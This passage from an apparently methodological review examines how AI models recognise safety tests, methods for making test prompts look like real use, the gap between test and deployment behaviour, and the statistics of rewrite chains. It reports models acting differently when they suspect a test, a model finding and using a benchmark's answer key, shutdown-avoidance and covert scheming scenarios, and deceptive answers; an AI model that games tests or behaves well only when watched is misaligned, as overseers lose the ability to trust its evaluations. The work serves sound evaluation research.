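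This preliminary work covers a single kind of test, and its only measured recognition result is for Sonnet 4.5. The author had the impression that Opus 4.5's recognition also dropped steeply, but had no reliable figures for it. The comparison with ShareGPT measured how often Sonnet suspected a test in each group. Sonnet might still have been able to tell a rewritten problem from a real chat if it had seen them side by side, since few people send a chatbot olympiad questions with perfectly typeset formulas.

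The evidence that rewriting preserves a problem's meaning is weaker than the evidence on recognition. The author compared Sonnet's accuracy before and after rewriting only on the 30 AIME problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. The author also admits forgetting to remove the standard AIME instructions and formatting when measuring accuracy on the rewritten problems, so Sonnet received homework messages with exam instructions attached. This error doesn't affect the recognition measurements, but it leaves open whether Sonnet would do as well on the homework messages alone.

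### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is the content. A student might well ask for help with a hard problem, but an employee's assistant rarely finds a memo about its own shutdown next to an unprotected configuration file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always mentioned the conflict when it judged a scenario to be a test. The editor could change almost everything except this conflict, and once it was allowed to drop the conflict too, the model's suspicion went away.

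Kissane and colleagues built a scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the scenario's win rate against a mix of real conversations was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. This is consistent with the contrast Souly and colleagues found between ordinary and sabotage tasks.

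A difference between the models is a less convincing explanation. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and is known for often saying that it suspects a test. If it is better at recognizing tests, the homework problems should have been harder to disguise.

In the scheming experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet both wrote the edits and judged them, and some readers suggested that a judge may recognise text written by its own model family. But the homework experiment also used one Claude model to write and another to judge, so a shared family can't be the whole explanation.

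The rewriters also had different instructions. The homework rewriter was told to imitate a particular kind of user, while the scheming editor worked from a list of the judge's complaints, and removing those doesn't necessarily make a text more like real messages. Nobody has tested how much this matters. A fair test would rewrite tasks with and without a dilemma toward the same target traffic, and use the same judge and question for all of them.

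Giving the rewriter real messages as examples may not be enough to produce the right style. In five single-message tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Kissane and colleagues gave the model that wrote the user's messages a file of real ones for inspiration, but the win rate did not rise substantially. This is a reason to check the measured features of every rewrite, as the construction algorithm above does.

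### Sudden changes along a chain

A commenter on the scheming experiment observed that recent Claude models' stated probabilities of being in a test cluster at two levels. In the commenter's own tests, models gave 0.7 to 0.9 while they found an environment unrealistic, and 0.1 to 0.3 once it was realistic enough. The commenter thought that a fall in the average from 0.95 to 0.83 could therefore be real progress toward the point where recognition drops sharply. This is informal evidence from a couple of environments, and the commenter asked readers to treat it as a single data point.

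Kissane and colleagues found a similar pattern when Sonnet 4.5 rated realism from 0 to 10. Its ratings of real conversations fell into two groups, and it sometimes confidently rated a real coding session as a test. Its ratings of simulated conversations clustered around a few widely spaced values, while win rates for the same conversations varied more smoothly.

Even a perfectly calibrated model's estimate that a prompt is a test would fall somewhat unevenly across rewrites. Suppose the features of version 0 make the odds 81 to 1 that it is a test, and each rewrite removes a feature that had multiplied the odds by 3. The probability of a test then goes from 99% to 96%, 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10%. The first rewrite lowers it by about 2 points and the fourth and fifth by 25 each, although all three remove equally strong evidence. A tester who looked only at the size of the drops would wrongly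 conclude that the fourth and fifth rewrites mattered most.

Converting each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), corrects for this. In the example, the log-odds fall by 1.1 at every step. A fall from 0.95 to 0.83 covers nearly a third of the distance from 0.95 to 0.20 on the log-odds scale, compared with 16% on the probability scale. The conversion helps less if a model outputs only a few round numbers, in which case the win rate is probably the better measure for a chain.

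Clustering also makes averages misleading. If every prompt scores either 0.9 or 0.2, an average of 0.83 means that 10% of the prompts have dropped to 0.2 and the rest have stayed at 0.9. The tester should report how many prompts fall on each side of 0.5, as well as the average. In the scheming experiment, the rewritten scenarios ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, so apparently none had dropped below 0.5.

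### Automated audits in 2026

Most of the larger experiments on realism concern automated audits, where one model tests another over many messages. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an update to Petri, an open-source tool for such audits. An auditor model receives a short seed instruction describing what behaviour to look for. It then writes the system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls.

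Anthropic added a realism classifier that checks each message from the auditor before the tested model sees it, and returns the message for rewriting if it is too implausible. Researchers also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing hints that nobody was watching, and moving opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation. They tried to keep the features the test needs, such as conflicting goals.

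The researchers ran the audits on ten models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the revised seeds alone reduced stated suspicion by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so 47.3% would lower a rate of 20% to about 10.5%. The researchers had repeatedly checked the changes against stated suspicion while developing them, so a fall in that measure is less surprising. They expected unstated recognition to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

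As a side effect, several models took less initiative in the more realistic audits. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had not noticed the opportunities for misbehaviour among the ordinary material. A chain of rewrites that adds incidental context could cause the same problem, because it makes the thing being tested harder to find.

Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and had the tested model help improve its own test. In critique refinement, their method, a copy of the tested model criticises each message from the auditor, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main condition, four drafts of each message go through two rounds of this process, and the audit continues with the best one. The researchers applied the method to 149 seeds and measured the win rate against 20 WildChat conversations.

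Their second method, DISH, is for coding tests. It runs the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine. They tried it on 12 coding seeds and 12 rephrased versions of them.

| Tested model | Win rate, all seeds: ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Win rate, coding seeds: ordinary audit | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
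| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every win rate rose, but all stayed far below 50%, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified more than nine in ten of the refined audits. With DISH, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. The results for critique refinement are somewhat circular, because copies of the same model chose the most realistic messages and later judged the win rate. But stated suspicion, which other models scored, also fell, so the improvement probably isn't just due to this selection.

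More computation per audit doesn't fully explain the gain. On a subset of 50 seeds, the researchers gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it try several branches of the conversation. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch reached a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement.

With more rounds, the audits became more realistic but followed their seeds less closely. For GPT-5.5, the score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. The feedback seems to be the cause, because GPT-5.5 took the test's purpose into account in its criticisms only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 wrote the feedback in a check on ten audits, the score recovered. Realism also improved among the audits that stayed close to their seeds, so drift can't explain all of the gain. This suggests that in a chain of rewrites, the rewriter should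 always receive the list of fixed items, especially if it also receives advice on how to sound more real.

DISH raised win rates but left stated suspicion about the same. Adding critique refinement cut Opus 4.7's suspicion score from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The combination also gave the highest win rate for every model, but GPT-5.5's was still only 9%. Evidently, a model can stop voicing suspicion about a test and still identify it when asked.

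Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits with the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, and compared each audit with the session it came from. Only what followed the first message was simulated, yet neither method on its own reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. In a test with many messages, even a perfectly realistic first prompt leaves plenty of other evidence that it is a test, so the later user messages and tool results would also need to be made realistic.

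## Whether safety behaviour changes when prompts look more real

Recognition and behaviour can change independently, so testers have to measure behaviour as well. The most direct evidence comes from Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate, a method that rewrites prompts in a single step, which Xiong and colleagues tried on six models. Five of the six gave far fewer deceptive answers after the rewriting. But the rewriting changed the task as well as the style, and the change in task may explain most of the drop.

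### How Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate works

The 371 prompts come from an earlier project on detecting deception. The model plays a character, such as an employee, a tenant or an athlete, who typically has a reason to lie when someone else in the scene asks a question. Each prompt comes with an honest and a deceptive example answer.

Xiong and colleagues made seven rewrites of each prompt, stopping there because further rewrites added little. An existing probe that reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B picked the most realistic one. The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 in their validation, and they counted a score of 0.103 or more as deployment-like. Judge models then compared each answer with the two examples and labelled it honest, deceptive or a refusal.

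The rewriting raised the mean realism score from 0.056 to 0.073 and the share of deployment-like prompts from 14.8% to 26.4%. Perturbing sentences at random instead gave a share of 15.1%, so random changes alone don't explain the rise. The table shows how the answers changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive after | Change in deception | Change in honesty | Change in refusals | Awareness elasticity |
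|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 55% | −39.1 | +16.7 | +22.4 | 1.294 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 26% | −29.1 | +31.5 | −2.4 | 1.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 55% | −35.6 | +13.2 | +22.4 | 1.173 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 40% | −23.5 | +5.1 | +18.3 | 0.759 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92% | 70% | −22.6 | +7.8 | +14.8 | 0.748 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 76% | −2.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 | 0.090 |

On average, deception fell by 25.4 points, while honesty and refusals each rose by almost 13. The fall in deception was statistically significant for every model except GPT-OSS 20B. According to the paper's abstract, Opus 4.1 had the largest fall, but in the paper's tables deception fell further for both Llama and Gemini.

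### Awareness elasticity

Xiong and colleagues summarise each model's change in one number, which they call awareness elasticity (AE):

AE = (1/0.3) × Σ Tᵢⱼwᵢⱼ / Σ Tᵢⱼ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the number of prompts whose answer moved from class i to class j after rewriting, and wᵢⱼ is the weight for that move:

| Before | To honest | To refusal | To deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
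| Deceptive | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With these weights, the formula reduces to AE = (d + r/2)/0.3, where d is the fall in the share of deceptive answers and r is the share of prompts that moved from refusal to honesty minus the share that moved the other way. For GPT-OSS 20B, d is 0.027, and d/0.3 equals its published score of 0.09. For five of the six models, the score is within 0.03 of d/0.3, so it gives almost no information beyond the change in deception. The exception is Opus 4.1, whose score is 1.235 while d/0.3 is 0.97, evidently because many of its refusals became honest answers.

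The researchers admit that the weights are partly subjective. For example, a model that stops lying and refuses instead gets the same credit as one that tells the truth. They defend the weights by pointing out that Bowker's test, a standard test of whether the moves between classes are lopsided, ranks the models in nearly the same order. But both measures use the same counts, and their agreement shows only that the answers shifted mainly in one direction, not that awareness of the test caused the shift.

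The divisor, 0.3, is the relative rise in the mean realism score. It depends only on the prompts and the probe, so it is the same for every model and doesn't adjust for how realistic the rewrites appeared to each one.

A bigger problem is that AE would be negative for the kind of model testers worry about, one that behaves well in tests and lies more on realistic prompts. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out, so a model that reacted strongly to the rewriting could score zero. AE therefore measures net improvement in the answers, and calling it awareness is misleading. The claim in the paper's abstract that AE grows with model size has little support, because only one pair of models in the experiment, the two versions of GPT-OSS, differs mainly in size.

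### Whether style explains the drop in deception

The probe still classified most of the prompts as tests after rewriting, with about 74% scoring below the threshold. About 43 prompts crossed the threshold, and none went back because a rewrite replaced the original only if it scored higher. Llama gave 145 fewer deceptive answers, so on at least 100 prompts it stopped being deceptive without a change in the probe's classification.

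Because realism rose only slightly, Xiong and colleagues interpret their results as lower bounds and expect stronger rewrites to change behaviour more. They also found that the larger models moved away from deception more often on prompts whose realism rose more. This is weaker evidence that realism affects behaviour than it would be if the rewrites had changed only the style, because a rewrite that departs further from the original could raise the realism score and change the answer for separate reasons.

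The change of task is a more likely cause. In one printed example, Claude plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. When the manager asks why the project was late, Claude cites unexpected technical problems. In the rewrite, the user is the employee and asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommends admitting the mistake. The first answer counts as deceptive and the second as honest, but in the first Claude was playing a character in a scene the user had set up, and no one was deceived. Claude could give both answers without being any more honest in one case than in the other.

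The other printed examples, about an athlete who took a banned substance and the co-worker named Emily, change in the same way. This is because the rewriter's instructions were to turn the question into one that the narrator asks for themselves, such as "what should I say when ...?" The switch from role play to advice probably affects most of the rewrites, despite the manual check described earlier.

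The switch also makes the labels hard to compare. The example answers are things a character might say, while an adviser's reply is about what to say. The judge's instructions class an answer as honest if it admits the mistake, and as a refusal if it discusses honesty or deception instead of answering. Advice to admit the mistake could arguably count as either. Two human raters agreed very closely with the judge on a sample of 500 answers (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). But this only shows that the raters and the judge applied the labels the same way, which they could do even if "honest" meant different things before and after the rewriting.

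The random rewriting can't resolve any of this, because the paper reports its effect on realism scores but not on the models' answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in deception came from paraphrasing alone. Nayan and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason why studies of test recognition need controls for rewriting. The realism score may also partly measure layout, as Devbunova found for a similar kind of probe, since the rewriter was told to remove labels, lists and headings.

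The experiment also doesn't measure whether most of the models recognised the tests, because the probe was applied only to Llama's activations. For the other five models, Xiong and colleagues infer awareness of the tests from the same change in behaviour that this awareness is supposed to explain.

The results contradict the paper's main warning that benchmarks often overestimate how trustworthy models are. The paper calls benchmark scores optimistic upper bounds, but the models were more deceptive on the original test prompts than on the rewrites. If the comparison were sound, the original prompts would have made the models look worse than they are, which the paper partly acknowledges in its conclusion.

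### The Evaluation Differential

A fair comparison has to present the same task in both settings. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, build this into a definition. Let P_T be the average rate of some behaviour when a set of tasks appears in test-like contexts, and P_D the rate when the same tasks appear in contexts that resemble deployment. The Evaluation Differential is

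ED = P_T − P_D.

A model has a separate ED for each behaviour, such as refusing, deceiving or solving a problem. To compare behaviours on different scales, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide ED by the pooled standard deviation of the scores. They also require the scoring rule to treat the same answer the same way in both contexts. Counting the rewrites of Xiong and colleagues as deployment would give Llama an apparent ED of +39 points for deception, but that number doesn't meet the definition because the task changed.

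The sign of ED determines which claims a test can support. Suppose a test finds secret scheming in 5% of runs, and the developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. If ED is −20 points because the model suppresses scheming when it appears to be in a test, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false. If ED is positive, the deployment rate is below 5% and the claim is true. In both cases, the test shows that the model can scheme, but estimating how often it does so in deployment requires measuring ED.

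An average over test and deployment contexts can't reveal ED, as Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with a simple example. One model shows a behaviour in every test and never in deployment, while another shows it half the time in both. If the two contexts are equally common in the data, both models average 50%, but their EDs are 100 and 0 percentage points. Testers who run a chain of rewrites should therefore publish the result for each version, not just a pooled score.

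The paper contains no new measurements. It reviews three published cases and concludes that none of them measured behaviour on matched deployment tasks:

- Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, from the shape of its questions, then found the answer key and used it. The report on this incident doesn't include a comparison with ordinary research requests.
- An Anthropic method for interpreting activations found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test for destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%. Nobody measured on matched tasks whether the model behaved differently when it showed these signs.
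- In the Apollo Research experiment described earlier, editing the model's reasoning about tests changed its rate of covert misbehaviour. This is the strongest evidence of the three, but a test in which someone has deleted the model's suspicions is still not deployment.

ED can also be large without recognition. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute work in which sycophancy differed by 24 points on the grader's scale between prompts phrased as questions and those phrased in other ways. A rewrite that turns an instruction into a question, as the rice example did, could change behaviour in the same way.

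### Telling a model that it is being tested

Researchers can keep the task fixed by leaving the original prompt unchanged and adding a sentence that announces a test. Jonnalagadda (2026) did this in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, as part of a study with 32,170 rollouts (single runs of a model on a prompt). The report is a draft that Jonnalagadda posted on a forum to ask for criticism, so it deserves more caution than a reviewed paper, although its main experiments were preregistered.

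In one experiment, six models answered 200 prompts, each with and without an announcement that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review the response, and that they would compare it with deployment behaviour. The prompts came from a collection that labels each one as written for evaluation or taken from real use. The announcement changed refusal rates by at most 1.5 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

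The label on the prompt was a much better predictor. All six models refused evaluation prompts more often than deployment prompts, by 7.5 to 13.0 points, and the difference remained statistically significant in five of them after correction for multiple comparisons. The study's project page, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, says the evaluation prompts "produced" the higher refusal rates. The draft report words this more cautiously, because the labels weren't assigned at random and the two groups differ in topic, format and probably danger. Without the announcement, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 18% of the evaluation prompts and 2% of the deployment prompts. If more of the evaluation prompts ask for something harmful, a model with no sensitivity to tests could show the same gap.

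Jonnalagadda then used only evaluation prompts about alignment, with 297 for Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B and 100 for the other four models. The announcement lowered Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 6.7 points and raised Qwen3-235B's by 5.4, with no clear effect on the others. The mention of deployment behaviour may have led Opus 4.7 to act as it would in deployment. But when Jonnalagadda tested each of the three clauses separately on all six models, none of the 18 results was statistically significant after correction.

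For Opus 4.7, the separate effects of the three clauses added up to −7.7 points, close to the −6.7 for the whole announcement. For Qwen3, they added up to +5.1, compared with +5.4 for the whole announcement. Every clause may have contributed a little, but the individual effects were too small to measure reliably. Testers who remove cues from a prompt one at a time could easily have the same problem.

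The study also measured how often the models mentioned a test in their reasoning. On the evaluation prompts in the 200-prompt experiment, the announcement raised this rate in Qwen3 from 2% to 23%, while its refusal rate stayed at 16%. In an earlier sample of safety prompts, the announcement had appeared to raise Qwen3's refusals by 22 points more on prompts where it made the model mention a test than on other prompts. When Jonnalagadda repeated the analysis on new prompts, the difference was −1.7 points, with a wide margin of error.

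A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested is a poor guide to whether its refusals will change. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that altering a model's activations can make it behave more as it does in tests without a proportional rise in how much it writes about being tested. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), test-like framing made GPT-OSS-20B write longer reasoning and hedge more, but hardly improved its accuracy. A chain of rewrites could similarly change how a model phrases its answers without making them any safer or more dangerous, so the scoring has to assess harm separately from tone and length.

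### Which kind of test the model suspects

A model that suspects it is being tested may still be wrong about what the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, distinguish between suspecting a test of capabilities, such as following instructions, and one of safety, such as whether the model will refuse. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts and had another model classify its reasoning. They chose the prompts that led to the most talk of testing, so the rates of suspicion are probably higher than usual.

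| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Averaged by prompt, the model complied 32.1 points more often when it suspected a capabilities test than when it suspected a safety test. Zhuang and Aranguri also steered the model by adding a direction associated with test awareness to its activations. The gap grew to 45.5 points when they steered toward awareness and shrank to 23.6 when they steered away. Among runs that mentioned a test, steering toward awareness lowered the share that mentioned only a safety test from 43.9% to 19.4% and raised the share that mentioned only a capabilities test from 28.9% to 57.0%.

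These differences could arise because the most dangerous prompts make the model both suspect a safety test and refuse. To check, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence with a remark that the user might be testing the model, and let the model continue 50 times for each of 52 prompts. It refused 58.7% of the time after a remark that didn't specify the kind of test, 48.8% after one about following complex instructions, and 70.7% after one about its ability to refuse. Compared with the general remark, ten of the 11 specific remarks changed the refusal rate in the expected direction, and seven of those changes were statistically significant. The paper's main text swaps refusal and compliance in places, but its detailed results are clear. A second model, OLMo 3 32B, showed a similar pattern.

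This is fairly good evidence that the kind of test matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Putting the word "refuse" into the model's reasoning may encourage refusal whether or not the model believes it is in a test. The 21.9-point gap between the two most extreme remarks also shrinks to 4.6 points without the 21 most influential prompts. Since there was no neutral remark for comparison, we can't tell how much of the general increase in refusals came from the interruption itself.

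The result means that a chain of rewrites can reduce test recognition without reducing refusals. Suppose that at version 0 a model suspects a capabilities test in 40% of runs and a safety test in 10%, because the prompts look like exam questions. After the labels are removed, the harmful request stands out more, and the model suspects a capabilities test in 10% of runs and a safety test in 30%. Total recognition would fall from 50% to 40%, but if the refusal rates in the table held for each kind of suspicion, refusals would rise from about 42% to 49%. Testers should therefore count each kind of suspicion separately at every version.

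The direction of the error can also vary. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) raises the possibility that a model complies more readily with harmful requests when the requests appear to have no real consequences. A test that the model recognises would then overstate the danger.

### Separating style from task

Researchers have shown that a model's safety behaviour depends on how a prompt frames a situation, and that the model's beliefs about a test can affect its behaviour. They have not shown that making a safety prompt look more real, with the task unchanged, makes a model behave more or less safely. To find out, testers need to vary style and task independently. Devbunova similarly crossed the purpose of a prompt with its format to study recognition, and the same design would work for behaviour.

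The deadline prompt would need four versions. Xiong and colleagues had two of them, the role play in test style and the request for advice in user style. The missing two are a role play in user style ("pretend you're my employee and you missed the deadline, so why's it late?") and a request for advice in test style ("Scenario: An employee has missed a deadline. Question: What should the employee tell the manager?"). The deception rates in this table are invented.

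| Task | Test style | User style |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 90% | 86% |
| Advice | 58% | 55% |

Most of the 35-point drop from 90% to 55% comes from the change in task. Changing only the style (across a row) lowers the rate by 3 or 4 points, while changing only the task (down a column) lowers it by 31 or 32. Comparing styles within a row also avoids the scoring problem, because both answers are of the same kind and the judge can hold them to the same standard. If the rates were instead 90% and 60% for role play and 88% and 55% for advice, style would explain most of the drop.

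The rows still need a control for rewording. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol that presents each item as a test, as real use and in a neutral frame. It collects seven answers to each of two paraphrases of every prompt, and averages the differences between frames over the paraphrases. It also separately checks the items a model is least likely to have seen in training, because a familiar benchmark question could produce the same difference. Under the protocol, a difference between frames is still only a fact about behaviour, not evidence of deception or hidden goals. A tester who crosses style with task should be equally careful about attributing a style effect to recognition, unless recognition was measured on the same prompts and changed along with the behaviour.

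Every version in a chain has to keep the same task. The last version of the deadline prompt would be a casual request to play the employee, not a request for advice. If hardly anyone in the target traffic asks for role play, no rewrite that keeps the task will resemble that traffic, and the tester has to write a new test based on the requests people do make.

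## How to choose the size and number of steps

Each step has to be large enough for the tester to tell its effect from paraphrase noise, but small enough that all the steps together stay within an agreed limit on the total change. With a fixed number of prompts, both requirements favour a short chain. Adding steps makes each change smaller and harder to detect. It also leaves each step a smaller share of the limit, which makes it harder to confirm that the step stays within its share.

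The limit should depend on the decision the test supports. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model misbehaves in at most 10% of conversations, and the rate on version 0 is 4%. A rise of more than 6 points would make the claim false. The limit for the chain has to be lower than 6 points to leave room for sampling error and for the gap between the last version and real use.

### Detecting a change

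To find out how many prompts a test needs, a tester chooses the smallest change worth detecting, δ. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size δ), the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference for a single prompt. The two constants add up to 2.8, so the smallest change a test can reliably detect is 2.8 times its standard error.

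Suppose the refusal rate rises from 20% to 25%. If each version used different source prompts, V would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.3475, and the tester would need about 1,090 prompts per version. In a chain, every version comes from the same source prompts, so the tester can compare answers prompt by prompt. V is then f − δ², where f is the share of prompts that flip between refusal and compliance. If 7.5% flip to refusal and 2.5% flip to compliance, f is 10% and the tester needs about 310 prompts.

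This saving occurs because prompts with the same result in both versions add nothing to the variance. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the same principle to check whether a version of a model that is cheaper to run has lost accuracy. They calculate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 at 50% accuracy and a flip rate of 10%.

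The flip rate for rewritten prompts may be higher than 10%. In *The Wording Effect*, a single rewording flipped about 20% of results on knowledge and mathematics questions. At that rate, detecting the same 5-point rise takes about 620 prompts. A tester should measure the flip rate in a small pilot before choosing the number of steps.

With 300 prompts and a 10% flip rate, the smallest change the tester can reliably detect is about 5 points. If the two ends of the chain differ by 20 points and the change is gradual, the tester can measure at most about four equal steps. The test-style control needs the same calculation, using the flip rate between the control and the user-style version.

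### Showing that a change is small

If a test finds no significant change, the change may be small, or the test may have had too few prompts to detect it. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the entire population. In equivalence testing, researchers instead choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and test whether the true difference is smaller.

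For a margin of m, the usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to reject a change of +m or more and one to reject a change of −m or less. Both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, or be neither, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out. These invented results, in percentage points, show all four possibilities for a margin of 2 points:

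| Observed change | Confidence interval | Change detected? | Shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.0 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0 | −2.0 to 4.0 | No | No |
| 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | Yes | No |

*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, gives a real example of the second row. Four models showed a detectable difference between the languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, which is within the chosen margin of 10.

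The result in the third row is common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, analysed 1,707 public comparisons between language models and compressed copies of them. In 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data neither showed a difference nor ruled out one of 2 points or more. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

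A margin should be justified by something other than the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it compares differ by 30 to 48 points, and repeats the analysis with margins of 3 and 7. That reasoning works for ranking models, but a safety tester needs a margin based on harm, because a 5-point change matters much more for help with building weapons than for excessive refusals.

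### How many prompts a five-step chain needs

Suppose a tester allows a total change of 10 points over five steps, or 2 points per step. If the observed change is near zero, the interval fits within the margin when

n ≥ z²f/m²,

where z depends on the confidence level. With 99% intervals (z = 2.576), 10% flips and a margin of 2 points, n is about 1,660 prompts. Running six versions of each prompt takes almost 10,000 answers.

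Even this is only a minimum. At 1,660 prompts the interval is exactly as wide as the margin allows, so any observed change other than zero pushes it over the limit. Chance alone will usually produce a change of a few tenths of a point or more. For an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero, the formula becomes

n = (z + 1.28)²f/m²,

which gives about 3,720 prompts. The constant is 1.28 rather than 0.84 because an unlucky result can fail on either side, so each side may use only half of the 20% risk of failure. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience paper, splits the risk in this way. Singh's tables use 0.84, so if the true difference is zero, a test of the recommended size has about a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%.

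All five steps also have to pass. If each has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, the whole chain passes only 33% of the time. Raising the chain's chance to 80% takes about 5,270 prompts.

Comparing the first and last versions directly takes far fewer answers. If 30% of prompts flip between them, about 115 prompts can show with a 95% interval that the change is under 10 points, provided the observed change is near zero. Having an 80% chance of showing this takes about 315 prompts. As explained earlier, the direct comparison also gives a tighter limit on the overall change, so the thousands of extra answers needed to test every step are worth collecting only if the tester needs a limit on each one.

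### Correcting for several comparisons

A chain with several steps may need stricter tests, depending on what the tester wants to claim. If the tester checks for a change at each of five steps at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is about 23%. The simplest correction is to test each step at the 1% level, which raises the number of prompts needed to detect the 5-point rise from about 310 to about 460.

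Holm's method loses less statistical power. With five steps, it compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the next with 1.25%, then 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, applies such a correction to every pair of models, not only the pairs a user wants to report. Testers should likewise correct for every version and behaviour they examined.

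The single claim that every step is within its margin needs no correction for multiple tests. If one step exceeds its margin, the claim can pass only if that step's test wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives this argument for a pair of one-sided tests, and it extends to any number of tests that must all pass. 90% intervals are therefore enough for this claim, and the minimum number of prompts falls from 1,660 to about 680.

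The 99% intervals are for a tester who wants to use all five results together. The chance that all five intervals contain the true changes is at least 95%, so the tester can add up their limits after seeing them. For example, if the limits are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1 points, the total change is at most 8 points, even though one limit is above the planned 2.

Testers shouldn't add up the sizes of the observed changes to measure total movement. With 300 prompts and 10% of results flipping at each step, a step with no true effect still shows an average change of about 1.5 points, up or down. Ten such steps would add up to about 15 points of apparent change.

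### How the cost grows with the number of steps

Let B be the limit on the total change. If k steps share it equally, each has a margin of B/k, and the minimum number of prompts is

n = z²f × k²/B².

How fast n grows as steps are added depends on whether f falls as the steps get smaller. If paraphrase noise causes most of the flips, f stays about the same however small the steps are, and n grows in proportion to k². If f falls in proportion to step size, one factor of k cancels and n grows only in proportion to k. The table uses a B of 10 points, 99% intervals, and a flip rate of 10% at five steps in both cases.

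| Steps | Margin per step | Prompts if 10% always flip | Prompts if the flip rate falls with step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 265 | 660 |
| 5 | 2 points | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| 10 | 1 point | 6,630 | 3,320 |
| 20 | 0.5 points | 26,500 | 6,630 |

These are counts of source prompts. The model has to answer k + 1 versions of each, so the total number of answers grows roughly as k³ in the first case and k² in the second.

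The flip rate probably falls at first as the steps get smaller and then levels off, because some answers flip even when the text stays the same. Hu and colleagues found that 7.5% of answers did so in their experiments. Once a step flips no more prompts than its test-style control, dividing it further only adds work.

The tester can divide the limit unequally among the steps. Suppose a pilot finds flip rates of 4%, 4%, 16%, 4% and 4%. With equal margins of 2 points, the third step requires about 2,650 prompts, and the whole test needs that many because every version uses the same prompts. The requirement is smallest when each margin is proportional to the square root of the step's flip rate. In this example, the margins are 3.3 points for the third step and 1.7 for each of the others, and the test needs only about 960 prompts. The tester has to fix these margins before the main test and use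 different prompts for the pilot.

### Searching for an abrupt change

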